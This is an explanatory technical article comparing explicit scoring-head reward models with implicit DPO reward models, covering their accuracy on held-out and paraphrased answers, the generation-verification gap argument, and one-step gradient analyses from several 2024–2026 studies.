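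But Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench, whose reasoning section consists of mathematics and code in equal weight. This allows a fairly direct comparison. The Razin figures below are the mean of that study's mathematics and code results after chat training, and all accuracies are in per cent:

| Study | Training data | Approximate size | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
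| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 83.0 | 71.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 |

When the training data is UltraFeedback, the two studies reach opposite results. Razin's implicit models are 15 points more accurate than the explicit ones (78.4 against 63.4 per cent), while Lin's explicit model is 11 points more accurate than the implicit one (83.0 against 71.7 per cent). Most of the reversal comes from the explicit models, whose accuracy differs by about 20 points between the studies, compared with about 7 points for the implicit models.

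Training-set size may again explain the difference, since the implicit models lead in the two rows with the smaller training sets and the explicit models lead in the two rows with the larger ones. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from a wide range of sources, so a random 2,000 pairs may include few that resemble mathematics or code, while 100,000 will include many more. Mathematics and code are therefore much less of a domain shift in the large experiment. A new scoring head also has to learn from scratch which directions in the hidden representation matter, whereas an implicit model starts with what the language model has already learned about correct code.

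Four rows with different datasets and starting models can't confirm this. Lin and colleagues called their Arena result surprising and said that reasoning under a shift needs further investigation, since none of their training sets tests it directly. So far, the claim that implicit reward models are better under domain shifts is supported only for small training sets and a few collections of mathematics and code.

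### Newer and larger models

*RMGAP*, the May 2026 benchmark on differing user preferences, covers a different task and includes two 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models with the same backbone, one with a scoring head and one trained with DPO. The scoring-head model ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4 per cent. The scoring-head model led in all four subject areas, by 5 points on reasoning and by 6 to 9 on writing, chat and safety. *RMGAP* also reports that the scoring-head model's rankings changed less often than the DPO model's when the prompt was paraphrased.

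This agrees with the chat results of both earlier studies, although *RMGAP* tested the two models as released and didn't train them for a controlled comparison. The lead on reasoning is also compatible with Razin's findings on mathematics and code, because *RMGAP* checked that all the candidate answers to reasoning problems were correct. The models had to choose the answer whose style suited the prompt, without needing to spot mistakes.

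These results provide little evidence about large models. Razin's experiments stop at 8 billion parameters and Lin's at 7 billion, which is small by the standards of 2026. *RMGAP* evaluated much larger language models, including one with 235 billion parameters, but used them as generative reward models.

The best hint about the effect of model size comes from the older leaderboard of Lambert and colleagues, which lists Tülu 2 DPO at 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model was more accurate on safety (83.9 per cent against 78.2) and reasoning (74.1 against 73.2). On the older preference test sets, where DPO models did worst, the larger model scored 52.8 per cent and the smaller one 49.5. The larger model was still nearly 20 points behind dedicated reward models a tenth its size.

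## Whether having to generate answers explains the gap

Implicit reward models rank new chat answers less accurately than explicit ones trained on the same few thousand chat preferences. One possible reason is their sensitivity to wording. Another is that an implicit reward model is also a language model that can write answers, so it may rank less accurately because it has to learn a harder task than ranking.

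Razin and colleagues trace the idea to hints in two earlier papers, *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) and *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024). Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Raising an implicit reward model's score for an answer makes the underlying language model more likely to write that answer.
2. In many tasks it is harder to write a correct answer than to check one. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and may take an hour to solve. Researchers call this difference a generation-verification gap.
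3. An implicit reward model therefore has to learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them.
4. With the same training data, the implicit model should therefore be the less accurate checker.

One of the two papers also contains evidence that any such handicap can be small. Singhal and colleagues used reward models to label new training pairs for another language model. A reward model with a scoring head and a separate DPO model trained on the same preferences performed similarly overall.

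The first two steps are hard to dispute. Razin and colleagues attack the third.

### Checking without generating

An implicit reward is a ratio, so a correct answer can score highly and still be very improbable, as long as the reference model gives it an even lower probability. Razin and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if, for every prompt, it scores each correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. A verifier has a ranking accuracy of 100 per cent on any set of pairs that each contain one correct and one incorrect answer.

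To build one, they start from the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, leave the incorrect answers alone, and divide everything by the new total $Z(x)$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\delta/\beta)\,/\,Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,/\,Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

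This is the formula for the best language model under a given reward, applied to a reward of $\delta$ for correct answers and zero for the rest. The implicit score of a correct answer is $\delta - \beta \ln Z(x)$ and that of an incorrect one is $-\beta \ln Z(x)$, so they differ by exactly $\delta$. If $p$ is the total probability that the reference model gives to correct answers, the new model's total is

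$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{p\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1 + p\,(e^{\delta/\beta} - 1)} \;\le\; p\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Suppose that $\delta$ equals $\beta$ and that the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts. The multiplier is then $e$, about 2.718, and the new model's chance of a correct answer stays below 2.72 in a billion. The new model ranks every pair correctly, but it would need about 370 million attempts on average to generate a correct answer.

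A corollary extends this to tasks of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a language model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length, so that getting a correct answer takes a manageable number of attempts. Multiplying that chance by a constant can't turn an inefficient generator into an efficient one. If the reference model's chance halves with every extra token in the prompt, even a multiplier of 3.5 billion makes up for only 32 tokens. So when the reference model is not an efficient generator, an implicit reward model can be a perfect verifier and still not be an efficient generator.

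The theorem proves that such a language model exists among all possible probability distributions. It doesn't show that a real network can represent this distribution, or that training on a few thousand pairs would find it.

### Larger margins

Setting $\delta$ equal to $\beta$ also makes the result look stronger than it is. Any positive margin is enough for perfect ranking, but the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes for more. This table applies the formula to the same one-in-a-billion task:

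| Margin divided by β | Chance of writing a correct answer | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a billion | 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 | 100% |
| 22 | 78% | 100% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the last row gives the margin at which the Bradley-Terry formula yields 90 per cent confidence. A perfect verifier with that much confidence would solve the task more than half the time.

In any verifier with margin $\delta$, the probability ratio of every correct answer is at least $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ times that of every incorrect one, so the odds of writing a correct answer must rise by at least the same factor. The argument from generation is wrong about ranking accuracy but partly right about confidence, because an implicit reward model that confidently rejects every possible wrong answer must become a good generator.

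Real training is less demanding, since the pairs contain only some of the wrong answers. A model can score those wrong answers low while probability moves to strings that appear in no pair. Razin and colleagues mention earlier work in which training lowered even the chosen answers' scores. The ranking can still be correct if the rejected answers' scores fall further.

### Hamiltonian cycles

To see what training does in practice, Razin and colleagues used a task with a well-known generation-verification gap, which involves Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits each point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip only requires looking up each step in the list of connections. But nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

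Each prompt described a random network of 10 points that contained at least one cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected answer in an order that doesn't. The team trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 such pairs, starting from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and repeated each run three times. They then had the implicit models write one answer to each training and test prompt.

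| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | – | 0 |

The implicit models checked cycles almost perfectly but wrote none, even for the networks they had trained on. Results were similar with 8 or 12 points, with more or fewer connections, and with other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

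The implicit models' lead amounts to fewer than three test pairs, so it is safer to call the two kinds of model equal. Zero successes in 1,200 attempts doesn't rule out a success rate of, say, one in a thousand, but that would still be tiny next to an accuracy of 99 per cent.

A network of 10 points is also small enough for an ordinary program to try all 3.6 million orderings, so the theoretical hardness of the problem hardly matters at this size. It matters more that writing a cycle was hard for these models, which the zero shows directly. Ranking may have been easy by comparison. If a rejected ordering jumps between unconnected points several times, a model only has to notice which of the two answers has fewer such jumps, whereas writing a cycle also requires avoiding dead ends. The argument from generation predicts a large handicap in this situation, but none appeared.

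This refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate answers before it can check them. It is weaker evidence about chat, where the accuracy gap occurs and answers aren't simply right or wrong. Generation could still make learning harder there, even if it isn't necessary.

### Intermediate tokens and the reference model

An implicit reward model also differs from an explicit one in that it relies on the hidden representations of unfinished answers, which might be misleading because the rest of the answer is missing. Razin and colleagues tested whether this explains the accuracy gap by training explicit reward models on the representations of all the intermediate tokens as well, and the gap remained.

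They allow for exceptions where the last token changes the meaning of everything before it. An extreme case would be an answer that recommends a treatment over three sentences and then ends with "Just kidding".

To check whether the reference model was to blame, Razin and colleagues also trained implicit reward models without one, and again the gap remained.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a similar comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, training every reward model from the same starting network on the same preferences. Models with a scoring head were the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by implicit models without a reference model, and then by ordinary DPO models. The reference model therefore reduced accuracy somewhat in this setting, but removing it closed only part of the gap with the scoring-head models.

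### Why DPO can produce weaker language models

Swamy and colleagues were mainly interested in a different gap, between two ways of training a policy, which is a language model considered as a writer of text. Policies trained with reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model usually beat policies trained directly with DPO. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same preference data and can't contain more information about the preferences than the data do. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

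In their experiments, the routes led to different policies. They trained an explicit reward model on the preferences, had a language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair for further DPO training. This beat ordinary DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the lead was about the same at every training-set size they tried.

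One explanation relies on the generation-verification gap. If a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, a fairly simple reward model can fit the preferences, and a network can learn it from fewer examples because it is simple. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the gap in difficulty between writing and checking in two ways. They first shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as easy as checking, and the advantage of the two-stage method shrank to at most about 1 point. They then replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a human. Scoring summaries perfectly by ROUGE-L requires the human summary, and anyone who has it can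 copy it. The two-stage method had no advantage in this test.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. A weakness that builds up over many tokens would have little effect on two-word answers. With ROUGE-L, the reward model was trained only on ranked samples and may not have learned enough about the human summaries to give useful labels.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reached a more conditional result. They assumed unlimited data and studied models too limited to express their targets. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the ideal behaviour, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some cases. They identify this situation with Swamy's generation-verification gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least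 as well as the two-stage method. Small experiments with GPT-2, in which they froze parts of the network to limit it, matched these predictions.

### Policies and rankings

These findings about policies are compatible with Razin's results on accuracy. Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two given answers gets the higher score, while a policy's quality depends on the answers it writes on its own. The language models in the margin table all rank perfectly, but their chances of writing a correct answer range from 2.7 in a billion to 78 per cent. A generation-verification gap can therefore make a DPO model worse at writing answers without making it worse at ranking them. Razin and colleagues accept that such gaps may explain why DPO produces weaker policies, and deny only that they explain the difference in accuracy.

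Swamy and colleagues do claim both. They also attribute the lower accuracy of their implicit reward models to the generation-verification gap, arguing that these models have to learn "a fundamentally more complex object". The two papers disagree on this point.

The complexity comes from having to spread a score over tokens. Shi and colleagues give the ideal next-token probabilities as the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(q/\beta)$ and rescaled, where $q$ is the true reward if the token ends the answer, and otherwise

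$$q(\text{token}) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{next token} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(q(\text{next token})/\beta\big)\big]$$

The value of a token thus depends on how the reference model would continue after it. In Razin's construction, $\exp(q/\beta)$ for an unfinished answer equals $1 + p'(e^{\delta/\beta} - 1)$, where $p'$ is the probability that the reference model would complete it correctly. For Hamiltonian cycles, a network would need to determine which partial paths can still become cycles, which is the same hard search problem. A scoring head only has to check the complete answer.

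So the distribution in the theorem exists, but it might be very hard for a network to compute. The Hamiltonian models evidently ranked their pairs in some way that took less computation. For example, they could have left most of the trip's probabilities unchanged and made the end-of-answer token less likely after a faulty trip. That would rank complete trips correctly without making the models any better at finding them.

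This leaves a milder version of the argument from generation, in which an implicit reward model needs more data because its target is more complicated, even though it doesn't have to become a good generator. Shi and colleagues proved such a result for two-token answers. The true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but spreading it over tokens removes this sparsity. With $n$ training pairs, the error of an explicit reward model shrinks like $k \log d / n$ and that of a DPO model like $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the DPO model would need about three times as much data for the same error, ignoring constants.

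The explicit model achieves this rate only with a method that searches for the best small set of features. This search is slow in general, and developers don't train scoring heads this way. Shi and colleagues also analysed a faster method, but its guaranteed error is larger than DPO's at the sample sizes (roughly $d^2$ and above) where their lower bound for DPO applies. Razin and colleagues object that the result depends on unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward.

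The experimental evidence for the milder version is more relevant to practice. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety and general quality. The model with a scoring head did better compared with the other model as the data got scarcer. This fits the chat results, where the gap on held-out answers was smaller with more training data, but a dependence on particular tokens could also explain those results. Paraphrase tests can better separate the two explanations, because rewording an answer changes its tokens without changing how complicated it is to judge.

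## How one training step changes each kind of score

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit reward models are less accurate on chat answers because they depend on particular tokens. They based this explanation on a calculation of how one training step on one preference pair changes the score of an answer outside the pair. If the pair trains a reward model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the score of "Sure" should rise along with that of "Yes", and the score of "Nope" should fall. According to the calculation, a scoring head can generalise this way, but an implicit reward model can't under the same conditions.

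The calculation holds the hidden representations of the text fixed, so training changes only the component applied to them. In an explicit reward model, this component is the scoring head $u$. In an implicit one, it is the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row of numbers for each token. Developers normally train the whole network, so the conclusions need separate testing on models trained that way.

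### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by repeatedly changing each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Let $\theta$ stand for the trainable parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The gradient of a score, $\nabla r$, lists how fast the score changes with each parameter. One step on a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ changes the parameters by

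$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, g\,\big(\nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big)$$

The factor $g$ measures how far the model still is from ranking the pair confidently. It is one half when the two answers tie and drops to 0.1 when the chosen answer leads by 2.2. It is always positive, so it affects how far other scores move but not their direction.

Now take a different prompt $\bar x$ and answer $\bar y$. For a small step, the score of this answer changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters:

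$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\big\langle \nabla r(\bar x,\bar y),\; \nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\big\rangle$$

The score of an unseen answer therefore rises if its gradient aligns more closely with the chosen answer's gradient than with the rejected answer's. This holds for both kinds of reward model, but their gradients contain different things.

An explicit reward model computes $\langle u, h\rangle$, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is simply the hidden representation $h$ of the prompt and answer. This gives

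$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

The tokens of an unseen answer affect how the step changes its score only through the answer's representation, so the step can raise the score of an answer that shares no tokens with the chosen one. The difference between the chosen and rejected representations leaves out whatever they share, such as the subject of the prompt.

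### Four one-word answers

To raise the log probability of one token in a given context, a training step on an implicit reward model moves that token's row of $U$ along $h$, in proportion to one minus the token's probability. It also moves the row of every other token $v$ in the opposite direction, in proportion to $\pi(v)$, because the softmax makes the first token's probability rise when the other tokens' raw scores fall.

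Suppose every answer is one token. The language model then predicts the chosen and rejected answers from the same representation $h_x$, with the same next-token probabilities. The step raises the chosen token's log probability and lowers the rejected token's, so the terms proportional to $\pi(v)$ in the two gradients cancel. The step therefore adds a multiple of $h_x$ to the chosen token's row of the unembedding matrix, subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's row, and leaves the other rows unchanged.

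Suppose a language model gives the answers "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". For comparison, suppose an explicit reward model represents the prompt and each answer by two numbers. The table shows how each score changes, leaving out positive factors that are the same for all four answers.

| Answer | Probability | Change in implicit score | Representation | Change in explicit score |
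|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8 | (1, 0) | +2.0 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 | (0.9, 0.1) | +1.8 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | (−0.8, 0.2) | −1.6 |

For the explicit model, the difference between the two trained representations is (2, 0), so each response's score changes by twice the first number in its representation. "Sure" gains a lead of 3.4 over "Nope", even though neither word was in the training pair.

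The implicit model still gives "Sure" and "Nope" the same score, because it measures change from the reference model and both probabilities change by the same proportion. Their rows haven't moved, so their probabilities change only because the softmax total does. If a step raises the raw score of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.432 for "Yes", 0.293 for "Sure", 0.177 for "No" and 0.098 for "Nope". "Sure" and "Nope" each lose 2.3 per cent of their probability, and "Sure" remains three times as likely as "Nope".

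The drop of 0.2 shared by "Sure" and "Nope" depends only on the starting probabilities. "Yes" was more likely than "No", so raising "Yes" used more probability than lowering "No" freed. If "No" had been more likely, the scores of "Sure" and "Nope" would both have risen.

An implicit model can still rank two tokens when only one of them appeared in training. In the example, "Yes" scores 1.0 higher than "Nope", and "Sure" scores 1.0 higher than "No". In each pair, training changed the trained token's score directly, while the other token's score shifted only because the total changed.

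### Longer answers and the coefficient rho

In a longer answer, each token has its own context, which consists of the prompt and the tokens before it, and each context has its own representation. The log probability of the answer is a sum over its tokens. The change in an unseen answer's score is therefore a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the unseen answer and one from a training answer:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\,\langle \bar h_k, h_l^+\rangle - \sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\,\langle \bar h_k, h_l^-\rangle\Big]$$

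Here $\bar h_k$ is the representation from which the language model predicts token $k$ of the unseen answer, and $h_l^+$ and $h_l^-$ are the corresponding representations for token $l$ of the chosen and the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues adapted the formula from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which studies why DPO can make the chosen answers themselves less probable. The coefficient $\rho$ has four terms:

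$$\rho_{k,l}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(v \mid x, y_{<l})$$

They are easiest to understand for a token $y_l$ from the chosen answer, whose probability the training step raises.

- The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The step raises the row of $y_l$, which helps every answer that contains the same token.
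- The second term is the probability of the unseen answer's token at the training position. The step lowers the rows of the tokens that competed with $y_l$ there, in proportion to their probabilities, and $\bar y_k$ may be one of them.
- The third term is the probability of $y_l$ at the position of the unseen token. The row of $y_l$ has gone up, so $y_l$ now takes probability away from $\bar y_k$ at that position.
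- The last term measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. The step has also lowered the rows of other likely tokens. If those tokens are likely at the unseen position too, they lose probability there, and some of it goes to $\bar y_k$.

For the rejected answer, all these effects have the opposite sign.

The coefficient always lies between −2 and 2. In the four-word example, the overlap is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3, so the coefficient for "Sure" and "Yes" is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. The others follow in the same way:

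| Answer | ρ with "Yes" (chosen) | ρ with "No" (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Sure | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| No | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Nope | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

If the two tokens are identical, $\rho$ can't be negative. If they differ, $\rho$ is negative when each token is fairly likely in the other's place and the overlap is too small to compensate, which is common for synonyms. Razin and colleagues therefore warn that training an implicit reward model can lower the scores of answers that mean the same as a chosen answer, and raise the scores of answers that mean the same as a rejected one.

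Different tokens don't always give a negative coefficient. If a third token is very likely in both contexts, the overlap is close to 1 and $\rho$ is positive. If the language model gave either token a probability near 1 in its own context, $\rho$ is close to zero. For example, a probability of 0.99 keeps $\rho$ between $-0.02$ and $0.02$. Most of the effect must therefore come from places where the text could have continued in several ways.

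An unseen answer of 200 tokens and a training pair with two answers of the same length produce 80,000 terms. The formula shows where each term comes from, but finding the sign of the total requires a computation on the actual model. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) uses a similar calculation in reinforcement learning, giving each token of a sampled answer a signed value for how much training on that token changes the likelihood of the correct answers.

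### A theorem about unfamiliar answers

To get a definite result, Razin and colleagues returned to one-token answers. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only the scoring head or the unembedding matrix.
2. Every training answer is one token long.
3. Some scoring head and some unembedding matrix rank all the training pairs correctly.

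The learning rate also has to be small enough, and the reference model has to be the language model as it was before training. The test pairs can use any prompts, but both answers must be single tokens that never appear as answers in the training data. Under these conditions, the theorem establishes the following:

- Both kinds of reward model end up ranking every training pair correctly, and their training loss approaches zero.
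- The implicit reward model has an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent on the test pairs at every point in training.
- The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that a particular scoring head, $u^*$, ranks correctly.

The second part holds because the softmax terms cancel within a pair. With $U^{0}$ for the unembedding matrix before training, the difference between the implicit scores of two one-token answers is

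$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\,\big\langle (U_{y_1} - U_{y_2}) - (U^{0}_{y_1} - U^{0}_{y_2}),\; h_x\big\rangle$$

Training changes only the rows of tokens that occur as chosen or rejected answers. All other rows keep their starting values, so the difference is zero for any two of those tokens. Every test pair is a tie, and ties count as half.

Even if the representations separated agreement from disagreement perfectly, what the implicit model learned about "Yes" still could not carry over to "Sure".

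Accuracy of exactly 50 per cent depends on using a reference model. Without one, the score would be the log probability, and "Sure" would score higher than "Nope" because it was three times as likely before training. Accuracy on unfamiliar tokens would then equal that of the language model before training, so preference training would still have had no effect on it.

### When the scoring head succeeds

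The third part of the theorem compares the explicit model with the scoring head

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\rangle \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training pair}$$

This is the shortest head that gives every chosen answer a lead of at least 1. Researchers call it the max-margin separator, because for its length it makes the smallest lead in the training data as large as possible. The theorem relies on a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues, which implies that gradient descent gradually turns the scoring head towards $u^*$. The loss never reaches zero, so the head keeps growing, and the pairs with the smallest leads come to dominate the gradient.

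The four-word example has one training pair, with a difference of (2, 0), and $u^*$ is (0.5, 0). Scoring with $u^*$ gives "Sure" 0.45 and "Nope" −0.4, so the explicit model will also rank them correctly.

The head can also rank responses incorrectly. Suppose the first number in a representation stands for agreement and the second for formality. In the only training pair, a formal agreement at (1, 1.5) is preferred to a casual disagreement at (−1, −1.5). The difference is (2, 3), and $u^*$ is about (0.15, 0.23). A casual agreement at (1, −1.5) then scores −0.19 and a formal disagreement at (−1, 1.5) scores +0.19, which is the wrong order. Adding a second training pair, in which a casual agreement is preferred to a formal disagreement, changes $u^*$ to (0.5, 0), so formality no longer affects the score.

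The theorem therefore guarantees success for the explicit model only if the representations and the training pairs together determine the right direction. Razin and colleagues checked this in their agree-or-disagree experiment. They computed $u^*$ from the language models' representations before training and applied it to the paraphrased answers. It ranked all of them correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97 per cent for the base models.

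This result is good evidence for the positive half of the theory, because the check could have failed. But the contrast between agreement and disagreement is about as plain as any a representation could contain. The same check would be more informative on chat answers, where the explicit models ranked only 68.7 per cent of the paraphrased pairs correctly.

The experiments also differ from the theorem in using Adam, an optimisation method that rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the trained heads may not point exactly along $u^*$. The negative result for implicit models still holds, because Adam also leaves a row unchanged if its gradient has always been zero.

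### Familiar answers to new prompts

A year earlier, Im and Li (2024) had proved a seemingly opposite result in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*. Under certain conditions, a model trained with DPO will, with high probability, correctly rank the answers to prompts it has never seen.

They too started with one-token answers and derived how a training pair changes the chosen answer's lead on a new prompt. Let $e_v$ be a list with a 1 in the place of token $v$ and zeros everywhere else. In the notation used here, the lead changes by

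$$\eta\, g\,\beta^2\,\big\langle e_{\bar y^+} - e_{\bar y^-},\; e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}\big\rangle\,\langle h_{\bar x}, h_x\rangle$$

Im and Li call the first inner product "preference sharing". It is 2 if the new pair has the same chosen and rejected tokens as the training pair, and 0 if all four tokens differ. The second inner product measures how similar the representations of the two prompts are.

After training on "Yes" and "No", preference sharing for "Sure" and "Nope" is 0, and the lead doesn't change. This is the tie in Razin's theorem. For "Yes" and "No" on a new prompt, preference sharing is 2, and the result depends on the prompts' representations. The two theorems cover different cases of the same formula. With fixed representations, an implicit reward model can generalise from one prompt to a similar one, but it treats the possible answers as unrelated labels.

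Im and Li's guarantee applies to data organized around $K$ concepts, such as personality traits. Each concept has one cluster of prompts that fit it and another of prompts that don't, and all prompts in a cluster have the same chosen and rejected answers. More training examples per cluster make the guarantee stronger. It is harder to obtain when there are more concepts, or when the same answer tokens recur across many concepts.

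Im and Li derived a bound on the error rate and a looser, simplified version, $2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$, where $Q$ is the number of training examples per cluster. Even for a single concept, the simplified bound falls below 100 per cent only when $Q$ exceeds 5 billion. It therefore doesn't limit the error at any realistic amount of data, and is useful mainly for showing which conditions help.

Their experiments are more relevant to practice. They used statements from the Persona dataset and trained Llama 2 to answer "Yes" if a statement fitted a persona and "No" if it didn't. They trained all the parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at a time. As the theory predicts, the chosen answer's lead grew more slowly with more personas, both on the training statements and on new ones.

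In a real model before training, the representations of statements from different personas were very similar on average. Subtracting their common component brought the similarity between personas close to zero, as the theory requires.

Razin and colleagues consider unfamiliar answers the more realistic case. This seems right for chat, since people don't choose between two stock replies. But their theorem doesn't match chat well either, because a training set of 2,000 pairs of chat answers contains most common tokens many times, and a paraphrase largely recombines them. Fixed answers do occur when a developer trains a model to give verdicts in the same few words every time, as with a generative reward model.

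Im and Li also worked out the change in score for longer answers. Their formula depends on the same things as $\rho$: shared tokens, the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and the similarity of the two next-token distributions. They didn't derive a guarantee for this case, which they describe as much more complex.

### How accuracy can fall below chance

The theorem predicts 50 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar answers, but in the agree-or-disagree experiment the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent of the paraphrased pairs correctly, which ties can't explain. When answers are longer, the two answers in a pair have different contexts after the first token, so the softmax terms no longer cancel and the ranking can move in the wrong direction.

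Shared words are one way this can happen. For example, the paraphrased agreements open with "My", as do half of the rejected training answers. The one-token analysis applies to opening words because the first tokens of all answers to a prompt have the same context. The paraphrased disagreements open with "I", and each training pair whose rejected answer opens with "My" lowers the score of "My" by 1 relative to "I", in the units of the four-word table.

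The word "I" occurs later in the other two rejected training answers, as in "Considering the statement, I say no". This should lower its score much less, because there the word follows a half-finished sentence. Many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, also use a different token for a word that follows a space.

A second way involves no shared words at all. Suppose that agreeing answers start with a one-token polite opening and disagreeing answers with a one-token blunt one. The language model then gives the final word these probabilities:

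| Final word | After a polite opening | After a blunt opening |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| certainly | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| no | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| nope | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The training pair ranks a polite "yes" above a blunt "no". The test compares a polite "certainly" with a blunt "nope", and both openings are new. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all polite openings lead to one representation of length 1, all blunt openings lead to another, and the two are orthogonal to each other and to the representation of the prompt alone. The new opening words are both unfamiliar tokens in the same context, so their contributions cancel and only the final words affect the comparison.

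The overlap of the polite distribution with itself is 0.455. The coefficient for "certainly" and "yes" is therefore 0 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.455 = −0.445. This lowers the score of the polite "certainly" by 0.445. The coefficient for "nope" and "no" is also −0.445, but "no" belongs to the rejected answer, so the score of the blunt "nope" rises by 0.445. The disagreeing answer now scores 0.89 higher than the agreeing one, although training rewarded agreement and neither final word was in the training pair.

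The cause is competition between synonyms. After a polite opening, some of the probability "yes" gains comes from "certainly". After a blunt opening, much of the probability "no" loses goes to "nope". In the one-token example, all four words competed in a single context, so "Sure" and "Nope" lost equally.

The experiment can't distinguish between these two mechanisms. Razin and colleagues describe training as having the opposite effect on paraphrased answers, which fits both. Testing with openings that appear in no training answer would remove the advantage that "I" has over "My". If accuracy then stayed near zero, competition between synonyms would be the more likely cause.

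The implicit models were 57.9 per cent accurate on paraphrased chat answers, so the harmful effects didn't outweigh the helpful ones there. Long paraphrases share many tokens with the training answers, and a shared token moves the score in the right direction if it occurred more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

### When the representations change too

Real training also changes the hidden representations, and Razin and colleagues offer several defences of leaving this out:

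- Other researchers have built competitive reward models on a frozen network, so the assumption isn't far-fetched.
- If the representations change as well, the terms in the formulas remain and further terms add to them. The further terms depend on the architecture of the network and are harder to interpret.
- Their own experiments trained every parameter, and the results went in the direction the theory indicates. They conclude that the further terms don't counteract the dependence on tokens.

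The first defence mainly supports the part of the theory about explicit reward models, because the reward model that Razin and colleagues cite has a scoring component on top of a frozen network, whereas DPO normally updates the network. They also list removing the assumptions of fixed representations and one-token answers as future work, and say that other factors probably affect how reward models generalise.

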